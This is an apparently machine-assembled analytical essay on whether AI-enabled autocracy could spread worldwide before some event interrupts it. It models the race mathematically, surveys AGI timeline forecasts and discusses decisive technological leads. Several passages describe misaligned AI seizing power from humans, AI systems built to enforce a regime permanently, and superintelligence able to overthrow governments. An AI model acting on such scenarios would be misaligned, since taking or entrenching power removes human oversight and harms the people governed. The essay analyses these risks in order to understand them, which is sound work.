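# Events that could halt the spread of AI autocracy before global lock-in completes

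## The argument that regional AI autocracy spreads to the whole world, and what could interrupt it

An AI autocracy is a regime in which one person or a small group uses artificial intelligence for surveillance, force and administration so extensively that the ordinary ways of removing the regime no longer work. In an open society, by contrast, people can criticise their rulers and replace them peacefully. Autocracy is as old as the state, but no autocratic regime has yet proved permanent, because rulers die, generals change sides or neighbours invade. Whether AI could change that is a fairly new question, and according to the EA Forum's *Totalitarianism*, the literature on long-lasting totalitarianism is still very small.

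One argument in that literature holds that if AI makes autocracy permanent wherever it takes hold, the world can lose open societies but cannot get them back, so given enough time it will lose them all. In this process of gradual absorption, countries become permanent AI autocracies one after another. It requires no conqueror, and the danger in any single year may be tiny, but it does require a very long period in which nothing else settles who governs the world. Several events could settle that first. One state could gain a technological lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. States could join, or submit to, a single world government. People or machines could spread through space too fast for anyone to govern them together. Or misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could cause a catastrophe that takes power away from humans. Any of these could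 stop gradual absorption, but none would necessarily leave the world freer.

### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Entry: in each period, every open society has some chance of becoming a permanent AI autocracy.
2. No exit: a permanent AI autocracy has no chance, or almost none, of becoming an open society again.
3. No interruption: the process runs for a great many periods and nothing ends it.
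4. Conclusion: eventually no open society remains.

Suppose, for illustration, that an open society has a 1% chance per century of becoming an AI autocracy, and that no such autocracy ever ends. The chance that the society is still open after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below one half after 69 centuries and below 5% after about 300. The whole world would take longer, because every open society has to fall. A danger that hardly anyone would notice in a lifetime therefore becomes close to certain eventually. But 69 centuries is longer than writing has existed, and this outcome requires that none of the events listed above happen in all that time.

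In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, Edson Reistad argues that the danger is urgent. The post, dated 23 February 2026, is listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)*, a collection of contributions to an event where users may publish unfinished work. Its core claim, as Reistad later summarised it, is that mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security all require weaker AI than human extinction through misalignment does. This claim concerns which technology arrives first, which would matter a good deal if AI progress paused. It supports the entry premise, since it means that a would-be autocrat need not wait for very advanced systems, but it does not support the assumption of a long uninterrupted run.

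A more general version of the argument applies to any stable state, including autocracy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) observes that if a society has a fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to end up in one eventually. The paper concludes only that society will probably stabilise some of its features, and leaves open which ones. This exposes a weakness in the autocratic version, because an open society might also make itself permanent, for instance by building AI systems that defend free elections as stubbornly as a dictator's systems defend the dictator. If countries can settle into either permanent openness or permanent autocracy, they will divide between the two according to the rates at which they enter each, and the conclusion that autocracy spreads to the whole world fails even without a dramatic event to interrupt it.

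The argument also needs a stronger entry premise than "some chance in every period." The chance must stay above some floor indefinitely. If it starts at 1% and halves each century, as open societies learn to protect themselves, the total chance of ever entering is only about 2%, however long the process runs.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

Of the argument's premises, the no-exit premise is the one that fits poorly with history. Finnveden and colleagues attribute the end of past regimes to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Nazi Germany, for example, ended after twelve years because it lost a war. They report conflicting evidence on how much rulers' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and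 China, whereas an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if ageing disappeared. If Sandberg is right, immortality would do little to prolong a dictator's rule while his guards were still human, so replacing the guards would matter more than stopping the ruler from ageing.

A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. A general strike also threatens a government that cannot run the power stations without the strikers. AI could greatly reduce this dependence on people. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that drones and robots that fully replace human soldiers could obey a single person or small group. They add that AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

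A regime would also have to hold to its purpose over centuries, and the philosopher William MacAskill describes a way to do this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. The rulers write a constitution, as complicated as they like, and align an AGI to understand and enforce it. The AGI could run the country directly, or every military and police machine could obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. The rulers store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many places so that no single accident can destroy it. They also reload the original copy from time to time to check that the AIs in daily service, which learn and change, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could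 summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Digital error correction can preserve data almost perfectly, but preventing drift is harder because an AI that learns about the world may come to value different things. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to a tested state and taking majority votes among copies with different histories. They add that a very conservative regime could suppress any line of reasoning that might change the system's values, even if that halts philosophy. They treat this as a less certain part of their case because, although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they cannot show that they have found every source of drift.

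Using one loyal AI to watch each citizen looks affordable, since it would eventually take only a small fraction of a regime's economy. By one estimate, hardware with computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

A regime does not need all this machinery on the day it takes power. MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, imagines leaders who can secure themselves for only ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. This is called "lock-in escape velocity". It makes the point of no return hard to date, because a country may have passed it while its regime still looks about as fragile as any other.

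Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an informed observer could predict. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. They prefer this to Toby Ord's definition, that key aspects of civilisation become almost impossible to change, because it is often unclear for whom change must be impossible. For example, a dictator with a loyal army could abolish the dictatorship tomorrow, but the future is still locked in if the dictator predictably will not. Global lock-in covers every actor powerful enough to shape the future, and gradual absorption is supposed to lead to it.

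This case for stability does not fully support its premise, because Finnveden and colleagues defend the stability of an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Much of their case depends on that dominance. A dominant institution has no foreign enemies and can forbid others from building superior AI. It can also use slow and wasteful methods to align its own AI, because no competitor is waiting to overtake it. A regional autocracy in a world of mostly open societies has none of these advantages, and foreign intervention, one of the four historical causes of collapse, would remain a full threat. Other societies can also weaken it without invading. Caplan argues that the sight of richer and happier societies abroad led Soviet party members to lose faith in their own system.

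MacAskill's more careful version, in the Forethought essay, is that a single country can install the same machinery at home, but its lock-in becomes indefinite only if the country later becomes the global hegemon or can stably keep a share of world power. So the no-exit premise is weakest at the start, when most of the world is still open and could put pressure on the first permanent autocracies, and it gets stronger as fewer open countries remain. The EA Forum entry also raises the possibility that AI could destabilise totalitarian systems or help prevent them from emerging, but notes that nobody has analysed this in detail.

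### The count of autocracies today

Counts of autocracies usually come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, compared with 91 and 88 a year earlier (Democracy Without Borders, *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*). Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could put them on either side, so the true number of democracies may be between 74 and 95. Autocracies are home to 74% of the world's people.

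V-Dem's list of 92 autocracies does not show which regimes, if any, are permanent. It includes 35 closed autocracies and 57 electoral ones, which hold elections that fall short of democratic standards. Many autocracies have fallen in the past. Nord and colleagues count only 36 democracies in 1975, and that number more than doubled over the next fifty years, even after the decline from its peak of 95 in 2016. Eighteen countries are democratising now, while 44 are becoming more autocratic. Autocracies that begin to democratise succeed 70% of the time, but that figure excludes those that never begin.

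This record shows that autocracy can be reversed. It is much weaker evidence that AI autocracy can be, because every exit in it happened under rulers who depended on human soldiers and clerks, and AI is supposed to remove that dependence. Nor does the fall from 95 democracies to 87 measure how fast gradual absorption is happening, since those eight net losses are, as far as anyone knows, reversible.

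### What an event can do to the process

That leaves the assumption that nothing interrupts the process. An interrupting event is one that ends gradual absorption before every country has succumbed, and it is tempting to think of any such event as a rescue. But an event can end the process in at least four ways:

- It can complete lock-in early. One ruler or one system gains control of every powerful actor, long before gradual absorption would have reached the last open society.
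- It can freeze a mix. The division between autocracies and open societies at some date becomes permanent.
- It can reverse absorption. Regimes that seemed permanent fall, and open societies take their place.
- It can replace human rule altogether, so that the question of which people govern no longer arises.

Completing lock-in early does not prevent lock-in, and neither do two of the other events under the definition given by Finnveden and colleagues, who give human extinction as one example of a lock-in event. Another of their examples is many independent groups sending colonisation waves in different directions, after which global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This counts as lock-in because an important feature of the future has become fixed, even though nobody rules everybody.

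An event that ends absorption, or even reverses it, may not prevent lock-in. The open societies that bring down the last AI autocracy might use the same stored copies and loyal machines to fix their own constitution permanently. MacAskill thinks the American founders' ideals could be locked in this way if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on them. Whether that would be a bad outcome depends on what the victors fix. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish an institution that resists all change from one that allows change only from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The second kind keeps much of the future open.

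The distinction is harder to apply in some cases, and perhaps the most troubling is a captured world government. Suppose that open societies found a world government for good reasons, such as controlling dangerous weapons, and a dictator takes it over forty years later. The founding ends gradual absorption, because no separate countries are left to absorb, but nobody at the time can know which of the four effects it will have. The capture means that its effect is early lock-in. This lock-in is also worse than usual in one respect, because there are no other countries to serve as refuges and rivals, as there would be if a dictator seized a single country. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports Caplan's worry that a more unified world government makes lasting global totalitarianism more likely. MacAskill allows that a world dictator might give up power or reflect at length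 on what to do with it, but he thinks reflection is less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing argument.

If an autocratic bloc and an open bloc can never conquer each other, the result may still not be a frozen mix. The entry premise does not depend on conquest, because an open society with impregnable borders can still become an AI autocracy through a coup or the slow decay of its institutions. If it keeps even a small fixed chance of doing so each century, absorption continues. The stalemate may even make matters worse, since it removes foreign intervention, the one cause of collapse that AI does not let an autocrat deal with at home. A real frozen mix therefore requires both secure borders and open societies that have become safe from internal takeover, and a military advantage for defenders can provide only the secure borders.

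If the world does freeze into a mix of autocratic and other regions, the value of that outcome depends on how much each controls, and estimates of "the risk of permanent totalitarianism" can differ wildly depending on whether they include it. Stephen Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that a totalitarian regime controls the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Clare multiplies a 10% chance that some AI system gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that the regime can then entrench itself permanently. This calculation does not cover gradual absorption. David Althaus, who had not thought about it at length, gives a considerably higher probability to such a regime controlling "a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future". Althaus sees real disagreement with Clare, but the estimates also differ because Althaus's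 includes any sizeable autocratic share, not only global lock-in.

If misaligned AI systems seized power, gradual absorption would end. No person or small group would rule, so the outcome would not be an AI autocracy as defined above, even if the systems began as a dictator's police force. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so a takeover would change who controls the future rather than end civilisation altogether.

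An autocracy can be permanent in the way described above only if its AI systems reliably do what the autocrat wants. If nobody learns how to build such systems, the no-exit premise loses its main support. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable AI anyway, misaligned systems are more likely to end up in charge than politics is to continue as usual. An autocrat who hurries untested systems into the army and the ministries may therefore help cause an AI takeover that ends the autocracy and every other government.

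### Which event an outcome belongs to

These events can cause one another, so adding up their yearly chances can count the same history twice. For example, a state with an overwhelming lead in AI might impose a world government on everybody else. Counting that history as both a decisive lead and a world government would overstate the chance that something interrupts absorption.

Each outcome is classified by the event that came first. If a leading state imposes a world government, the outcome counts as a decisive lead. If states of comparable strength negotiate one among themselves, it counts as a world government, even if a dictator later captures it and so determines what sort of world results. If one state already dominates its rivals and then claims the nearby stars, the outcome counts as a decisive lead rather than as settlement of space.

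The event and its effect need separate entries because the rule covers only the event. In the case of the captured world government, the event is its founding and the effect, forty years later, is early lock-in. Thresholds also require some judgement. A lead counts only once it is large enough to dominate all rivals, so one laboratory being a few months ahead of another does not qualify. If a state's AI escapes control while the state is still racing towards such a lead, the outcome is classified under misaligned AI. If the state has already subdued its rivals when its AI turns against it, the outcome is classified under the decisive lead, and the effect is still the replacement of human rule.

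## Whether absorption or an interrupting event is likely to come first

Gradual absorption leads to global lock-in only if it finishes before anything interrupts it. Nobody knows how quickly the remaining open societies would be absorbed or how soon the first interrupting event would occur, but a simple model shows how fast absorption would have to be, relative to the rate of interrupting events, to be likely to finish first.

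### The race formula

Suppose the world contains *n* open societies. Each becomes a permanent AI autocracy, or "falls", at the same constant yearly rate *h*, whatever happens to the others. Interrupting events of all kinds occur at a combined constant yearly rate *k*. Let *r* be the ratio *k*/*h*. If *r* is 1, an interrupting event is as likely in a given year as the fall of one particular society, such as Denmark.

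Now take a moment when *i* open societies remain. Any of them might fall, so falls come at a rate of *i* times *h*, while events still come at rate *k*. The chance that the next thing to happen is a fall is therefore *ih*/(*ih* + *k*), and dividing top and bottom by *h* gives *i*/(*i* + *r*). With constant rates, the time already spent waiting makes no difference, so the same calculation applies after each fall with one society fewer. Absorption wins only if a fall comes next every single time, down to the last society. The chance of that is the product of all the fractions:

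1/(1 + *r*) × 2/(2 + *r*) × … × *n*/(*n* + *r*)

If there are 90 open societies, close to the 87 democracies in V-Dem's latest count, and *r* is 1, almost everything in the product cancels, leaving a 1/91 chance that absorption finishes before the event. Treating the event as one more country on the list gives the same answer, because each of the 91 is equally likely to come last, and absorption finishes first only if the event comes last.

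The table gives the results for 90 separate societies and for three blocs whose members fall together. Its last column is the expected share of open societies that have already fallen when the event occurs. This share is 1/(1 + *r*), because each society has probability *h*/(*h* + *k*) of falling before the event.

| *r* (event rate ÷ absorption rate) | Absorption finishes first, 90 societies | Absorption finishes first, 3 blocs | Expected share already fallen |
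|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 84% | 91% |
| 1 | 1.1% (1 in 91) | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | about 1 in 17 trillion | 0.3% | 9% |

For 90 societies, the break-even point is an *r* of about 0.14. If each society has a 1% chance of falling per year, absorption is more likely to come first only when the average wait for an interrupting event is more than 700 years.

Part of the reason is that complete absorption is slow. While *i* societies remain, the average wait for the next fall is 1/(*ih*) years, so absorbing all 90 societies takes about 5.08/*h* years on average. That is about 508 years at 1% a year and about 51,000 at 1% a century. At the faster rate, the first fall takes about 13 months, but the last ten take 293 years in total, including a century for the very last. Most of the time in which an event could interrupt absorption therefore comes when the world is already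 mostly autocratic.

No established estimate of *h* exists, so 1% a year is only an illustration, though not an implausible one. The rate would have been about that high if the eight net losses in V-Dem's count of democracies since 2016 had all been permanent.

The formula contains *k* and *h* only as a ratio. If AI makes it ten times easier for rulers to entrench themselves and also makes interrupting events ten times more frequent, absorbing 90 societies takes 51 years instead of 508, but the chance that absorption finishes first is still 1 in 91. To argue that absorption will come first, one therefore has to show that AI will speed up autocracy more than it speeds up everything else that could settle the world's future. Reistad claims that the tools of repression need weaker AI than human extinction does, which suggests that *h* may rise some years before *k* does.

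Countries that fall together count as one unit, and fewer units make absorption more likely to finish. An alliance's members could fall together if they all relied on the same military AI and one conspirator gained control of it. At *r* = 1, grouping 90 societies into three blocs raises the chance of complete absorption from about 1% to 25%, and if all open societies counted as one unit, it would be 50%. The number of democracies may therefore be a poor guide to how safe they are.

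The last column matters just as much, since an event can come long before absorption is complete and still be too late for many countries. When *r* is 1, the number of societies that have fallen when the event comes is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 90. Interrupting the process leaves the world divided as it was at that point, so absorption can do great damage even if it almost never finishes.

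### Where the assumptions fail

Constant rates are unrealistic, but the formula still holds if *h* and *k* rise and fall in proportion, because that changes only the timing. It becomes unreliable when one rate changes without the other.

That could happen if each fall makes the next more likely, since isolated open societies would have fewer allies and more hostile neighbours. Suppose that falls continue at their initial worldwide rate, so that the danger to each survivor grows as the others disappear. Absorption of 90 societies then takes about 100 years on average at an initial *h* of 1%, because the last few no longer take so long to fall. Under this plausible assumption, the chance that absorption finishes first at *r* = 1 rises from 1.1% to 37%. If the survivors instead learn to protect themselves, the last few take even longer to fall, and absorption may never finish.

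Societies also differ in how vulnerable they are. Absorption is complete only when the most resistant society has fallen, so the chance that it finishes before an interrupting event can't exceed the chance that this society falls before the event. Suppose that such events come once in a thousand years on average. If 90 societies each fall at a rate of 1% a year, absorption has a 61% chance of finishing first. If one of them instead falls at a rate of 0.1% a year, that chance is at most 50%. A few very robust democracies could therefore do more to prevent complete absorption than a general improvement across all democracies, though they would do little for the countries that fell in the meantime.

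Nobody knows *r*, so the chance of absorption should be averaged over the plausible values of *r* rather than calculated from a single best guess. If *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, averaging the two chances gives about 30%, while putting the average value of *r*, about 5, into the formula gives less than one in 50 million. Nearly all the danger comes from the scenarios where events are rare, so someone who thinks events are probably frequent should still worry about absorption if they give even a modest probability to being wrong.

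### Which events depend on advanced AI

The least realistic assumption is that *k* is constant, because most of the events depend on technology that is not yet fully developed. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI needs powerful AI by definition. A decisive technological lead could in principle come from some other invention, but people who currently expect one think it will come from AI that speeds up research and production. Rapid expansion into space would need an enormous industrial base, which is hard to imagine soon without machines that can build and run it.

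A world government is the exception, because states could negotiate one with existing technology, though they have so far chosen not to. AI might still make it easier to negotiate. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes treaties under which two countries align all their military and police AIs to the agreement, and each inspects the other's systems to confirm this. Such a treaty would remove much of the fear of cheating that stops rivals from giving up power.

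MacAskill assumes that AGI would drive explosive technological growth, so within years or decades the world would go through many of the developments that could lock in its future. He thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI. If he is right, *k* is low today and will jump when AGI arrives, and its size depends largely on when that happens.

### Forecasts of when such AI will arrive

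The slowest recent forecast is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, give 2047.

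Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March gives an estimate of September 2032. As 80,000 Hours points out, the Metaculus definition of AGI is odd. It requires general robotic skills, which are lagging, but not the ability to work independently over long periods or to have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore qualify as AGI without being able to do most remote jobs, or fail to qualify even if it transformed science.

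These forecasts were made before the evidence of autumn 2026, and several people who follow AI closely have since shifted to much earlier dates. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, describes such a change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

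Patel's main reason is mathematics, where AI went from winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI research rarely needs either. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas an AI laboratory mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and it can find that out by persistently searching through known ideas. This is a good answer, but it assumes that experiments on large models can give feedback as cheaply and reliably as a proof checker does.

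The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects even faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher, roughly, as AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs. All the group's forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a pioneer of AI alignment research, sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year.

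Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. In such an explosion, better AIs would use the same chips more efficiently, which would produce still better AIs, and the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stopped. Erdil does not think that the evidence justifies much confidence in that. If chips and data are the bottleneck, software cannot improve much faster than their supply grows.

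How far to trust these dates depends partly on how accurate recent forecasts of AI progress have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. For example, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

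That record is a reason to discount the 2050 median, but it does not show that the most aggressive forecasters are right. They have revised their dates repeatedly. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's autumn revision relies most heavily on one report about one company.

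### The evidence that progress is accelerating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that a probability below 4%. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which is best.

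Evidence from OpenAI is easier to inspect. In November the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

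gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a fairly mundane explanation for the steeper line. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once. If so, the slope reflects catching up and should flatten again. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then leapt between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact.

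Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader measures of ability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that predicts text better may not yet make equally good use of a long chain of reasoning.

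An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three of its four measures showed this acceleration. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed progress at a constant rate.

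OpenAI's earlier speedup suggests another explanation for the Anthropic data. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then progressed at a steady rate. If large-scale reasoning training caused both speedups, and Anthropic started it later, AI coding agents need not have caused the second one.

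A single doubling in the speed of progress brings AGI closer, but a feedback loop would also let the leading developer pull steadily away from its rivals, making a decisive lead more likely. On present evidence, progress is clearly fast and has accelerated at least once. It is much less certain that AI is now driving a further, self-reinforcing acceleration, and the Anthropic report is the strongest evidence for this.

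### From AI forecasts to an event rate

Metaculus's forecasts of 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033 both correspond to about a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year. Multiplying the probabilities attached to the Forecasting Research Institute's dates by its 80% chance of arrival gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, or about 2% a year.

If open societies fall at 1% a year, about 9% of them will have fallen by the time AGI arrives on the Metaculus rate, and about a third on the slower rate. If they fall at 1% a century, the figure is at most half a percent in either case. So unless *h* is already much higher than anything in the historical record suggests, most of today's open societies will probably still be open when AGI arrives.

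These arrival rates can't serve as *k*, though, because AGI arrives only once, and its arrival only creates an opportunity for several interrupting events, perhaps none of which will follow. Suppose that AGI has a 70% chance of leading to one and that nothing else ever could. Absorption then has about a 30% chance of eventually finishing, whenever AGI comes, provided that *h* never fades. If AGI comes early, autocracy will have absorbed a smaller share of countries by the time of the event, but the chance that no event comes at all will change little. A long pause in AI development would lengthen the wait for an event by holding *k* down while existing surveillance tools continued to spread.

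There is no good estimate of the chance that AGI leads to such an event. MacAskill judges a hegemon reasonably likely but doesn't give a probability. He estimates that the variance in the value of the long-run future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This measures how much gets settled rather than the probability of an event, but it suggests that he expects much to remain open in 2100.

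AGI would presumably speed up absorption too, since a permanent autocracy depends on it. If an interrupting event were certain to come exactly twenty years after AGI, absorption would have to be extraordinarily fast to finish first. For an even chance of absorbing 90 independent societies by then, each would have to face about a 22% risk of being absorbed every year. For three blocs, an annual risk of nearly 8% each would be enough.

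## One state or bloc gains a decisive technological lead

If AGI arrives while most open societies still survive, it could end their gradual absorption into autocracy by putting one country so far ahead that it can decide every other country's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, defining it as technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Tom Davidson, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought, 2025). A state with such a lead might not use it, and could leave its neighbours alone for years while they went on falling to autocracy one by one.

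A state or bloc with a decisive technological lead could come to dominate its rivals by force or by economic growth. It could acquire weapons they cannot resist, or it could attack nobody and grow until it produces nearly everything and its rivals matter as little to it as San Marino does to Italy. An economic lead can pay for a military one, so the leader may end up with both, but growth looks less like aggression and gives rivals no obvious moment to respond.

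### The military route

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies, for example by suddenly destroying their power grids with a cyberweapon, but those enemies could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

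Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition, because a country that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse its orders. A decisive military lead therefore requires a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide this through sensors that reveal every submarine, systems that find every mobile launcher, or an effective missile defence. All are speculative, and they would have to work almost perfectly at the first attempt, since a handful of surviving warheads could kill millions of people.

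The argument for taking the possibility seriously is that AI could speed up AI research. The same paper describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The leading state or bloc could then apply the resulting systems to every branch of weapons research at once.

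### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson's argument begins with ordinary growth. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this if machines also took over physical work, because a country could then turn output directly into more labour. More labour produces more output, which pays for more labour, so growth accelerates as the economy gets bigger. Davidson represents this with an equation:

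*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *cY*₀*t*)

*Y*(*t*) is output after *t* years, *Y*₀ is output at the start and *c* is a constant. The growth rate is *c* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. The table shows how economies that start at 60 and 40 units grow when *c* is 1/6000.

| Year | Larger economy (yearly growth) | Smaller economy (yearly growth) | Larger economy's share |
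|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (1%) | 40 (0.7%) | 60% |
| 50 | 120 (2%) | 60 (1%) | 67% |
| 90 | 600 (10%) | 100 (1.7%) | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 (100%) | 118 (2%) | 98% |

The smaller economy's share of total output falls from 40% to 2%, even though its output and growth rate both nearly triple. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so it can describe only a period of acceleration before land, energy or raw materials run short. Davidson thinks output would need to double every couple of years during that period for one country to end up producing nearly everything. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks near the limits of technology.

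If countries trade freely, each benefits from the others' size, so the biggest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it. Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States above half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. A quarter cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American output to everyone else's. The comparison is also generous, since Britain started small and never came close to half of world output. A bloc has an easier task, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

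But no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could threaten to stop trading and negotiate terms that preserve its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually. Even if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output by two-thirds, the leader's share would stay the same and rapid growth would soon make up the loss.

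The equation supports him on how little the leader loses by waiting to separate. If the economies of size 60 and 40 trade freely and keep their relative sizes, their combined output becomes infinite in year 60. If they never trade, the larger economy reaches that point alone in year 100. If they trade until year 50 and then separate, it gets there in about year 67. That is only seven years later than if they had kept trading, but the smaller economy has had 50 years to copy the leader's technology.

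The objection that worries Davidson most is that followers can copy the leader. They can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. AI has spread in the same way. Davidson notes that OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 reasoning model with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

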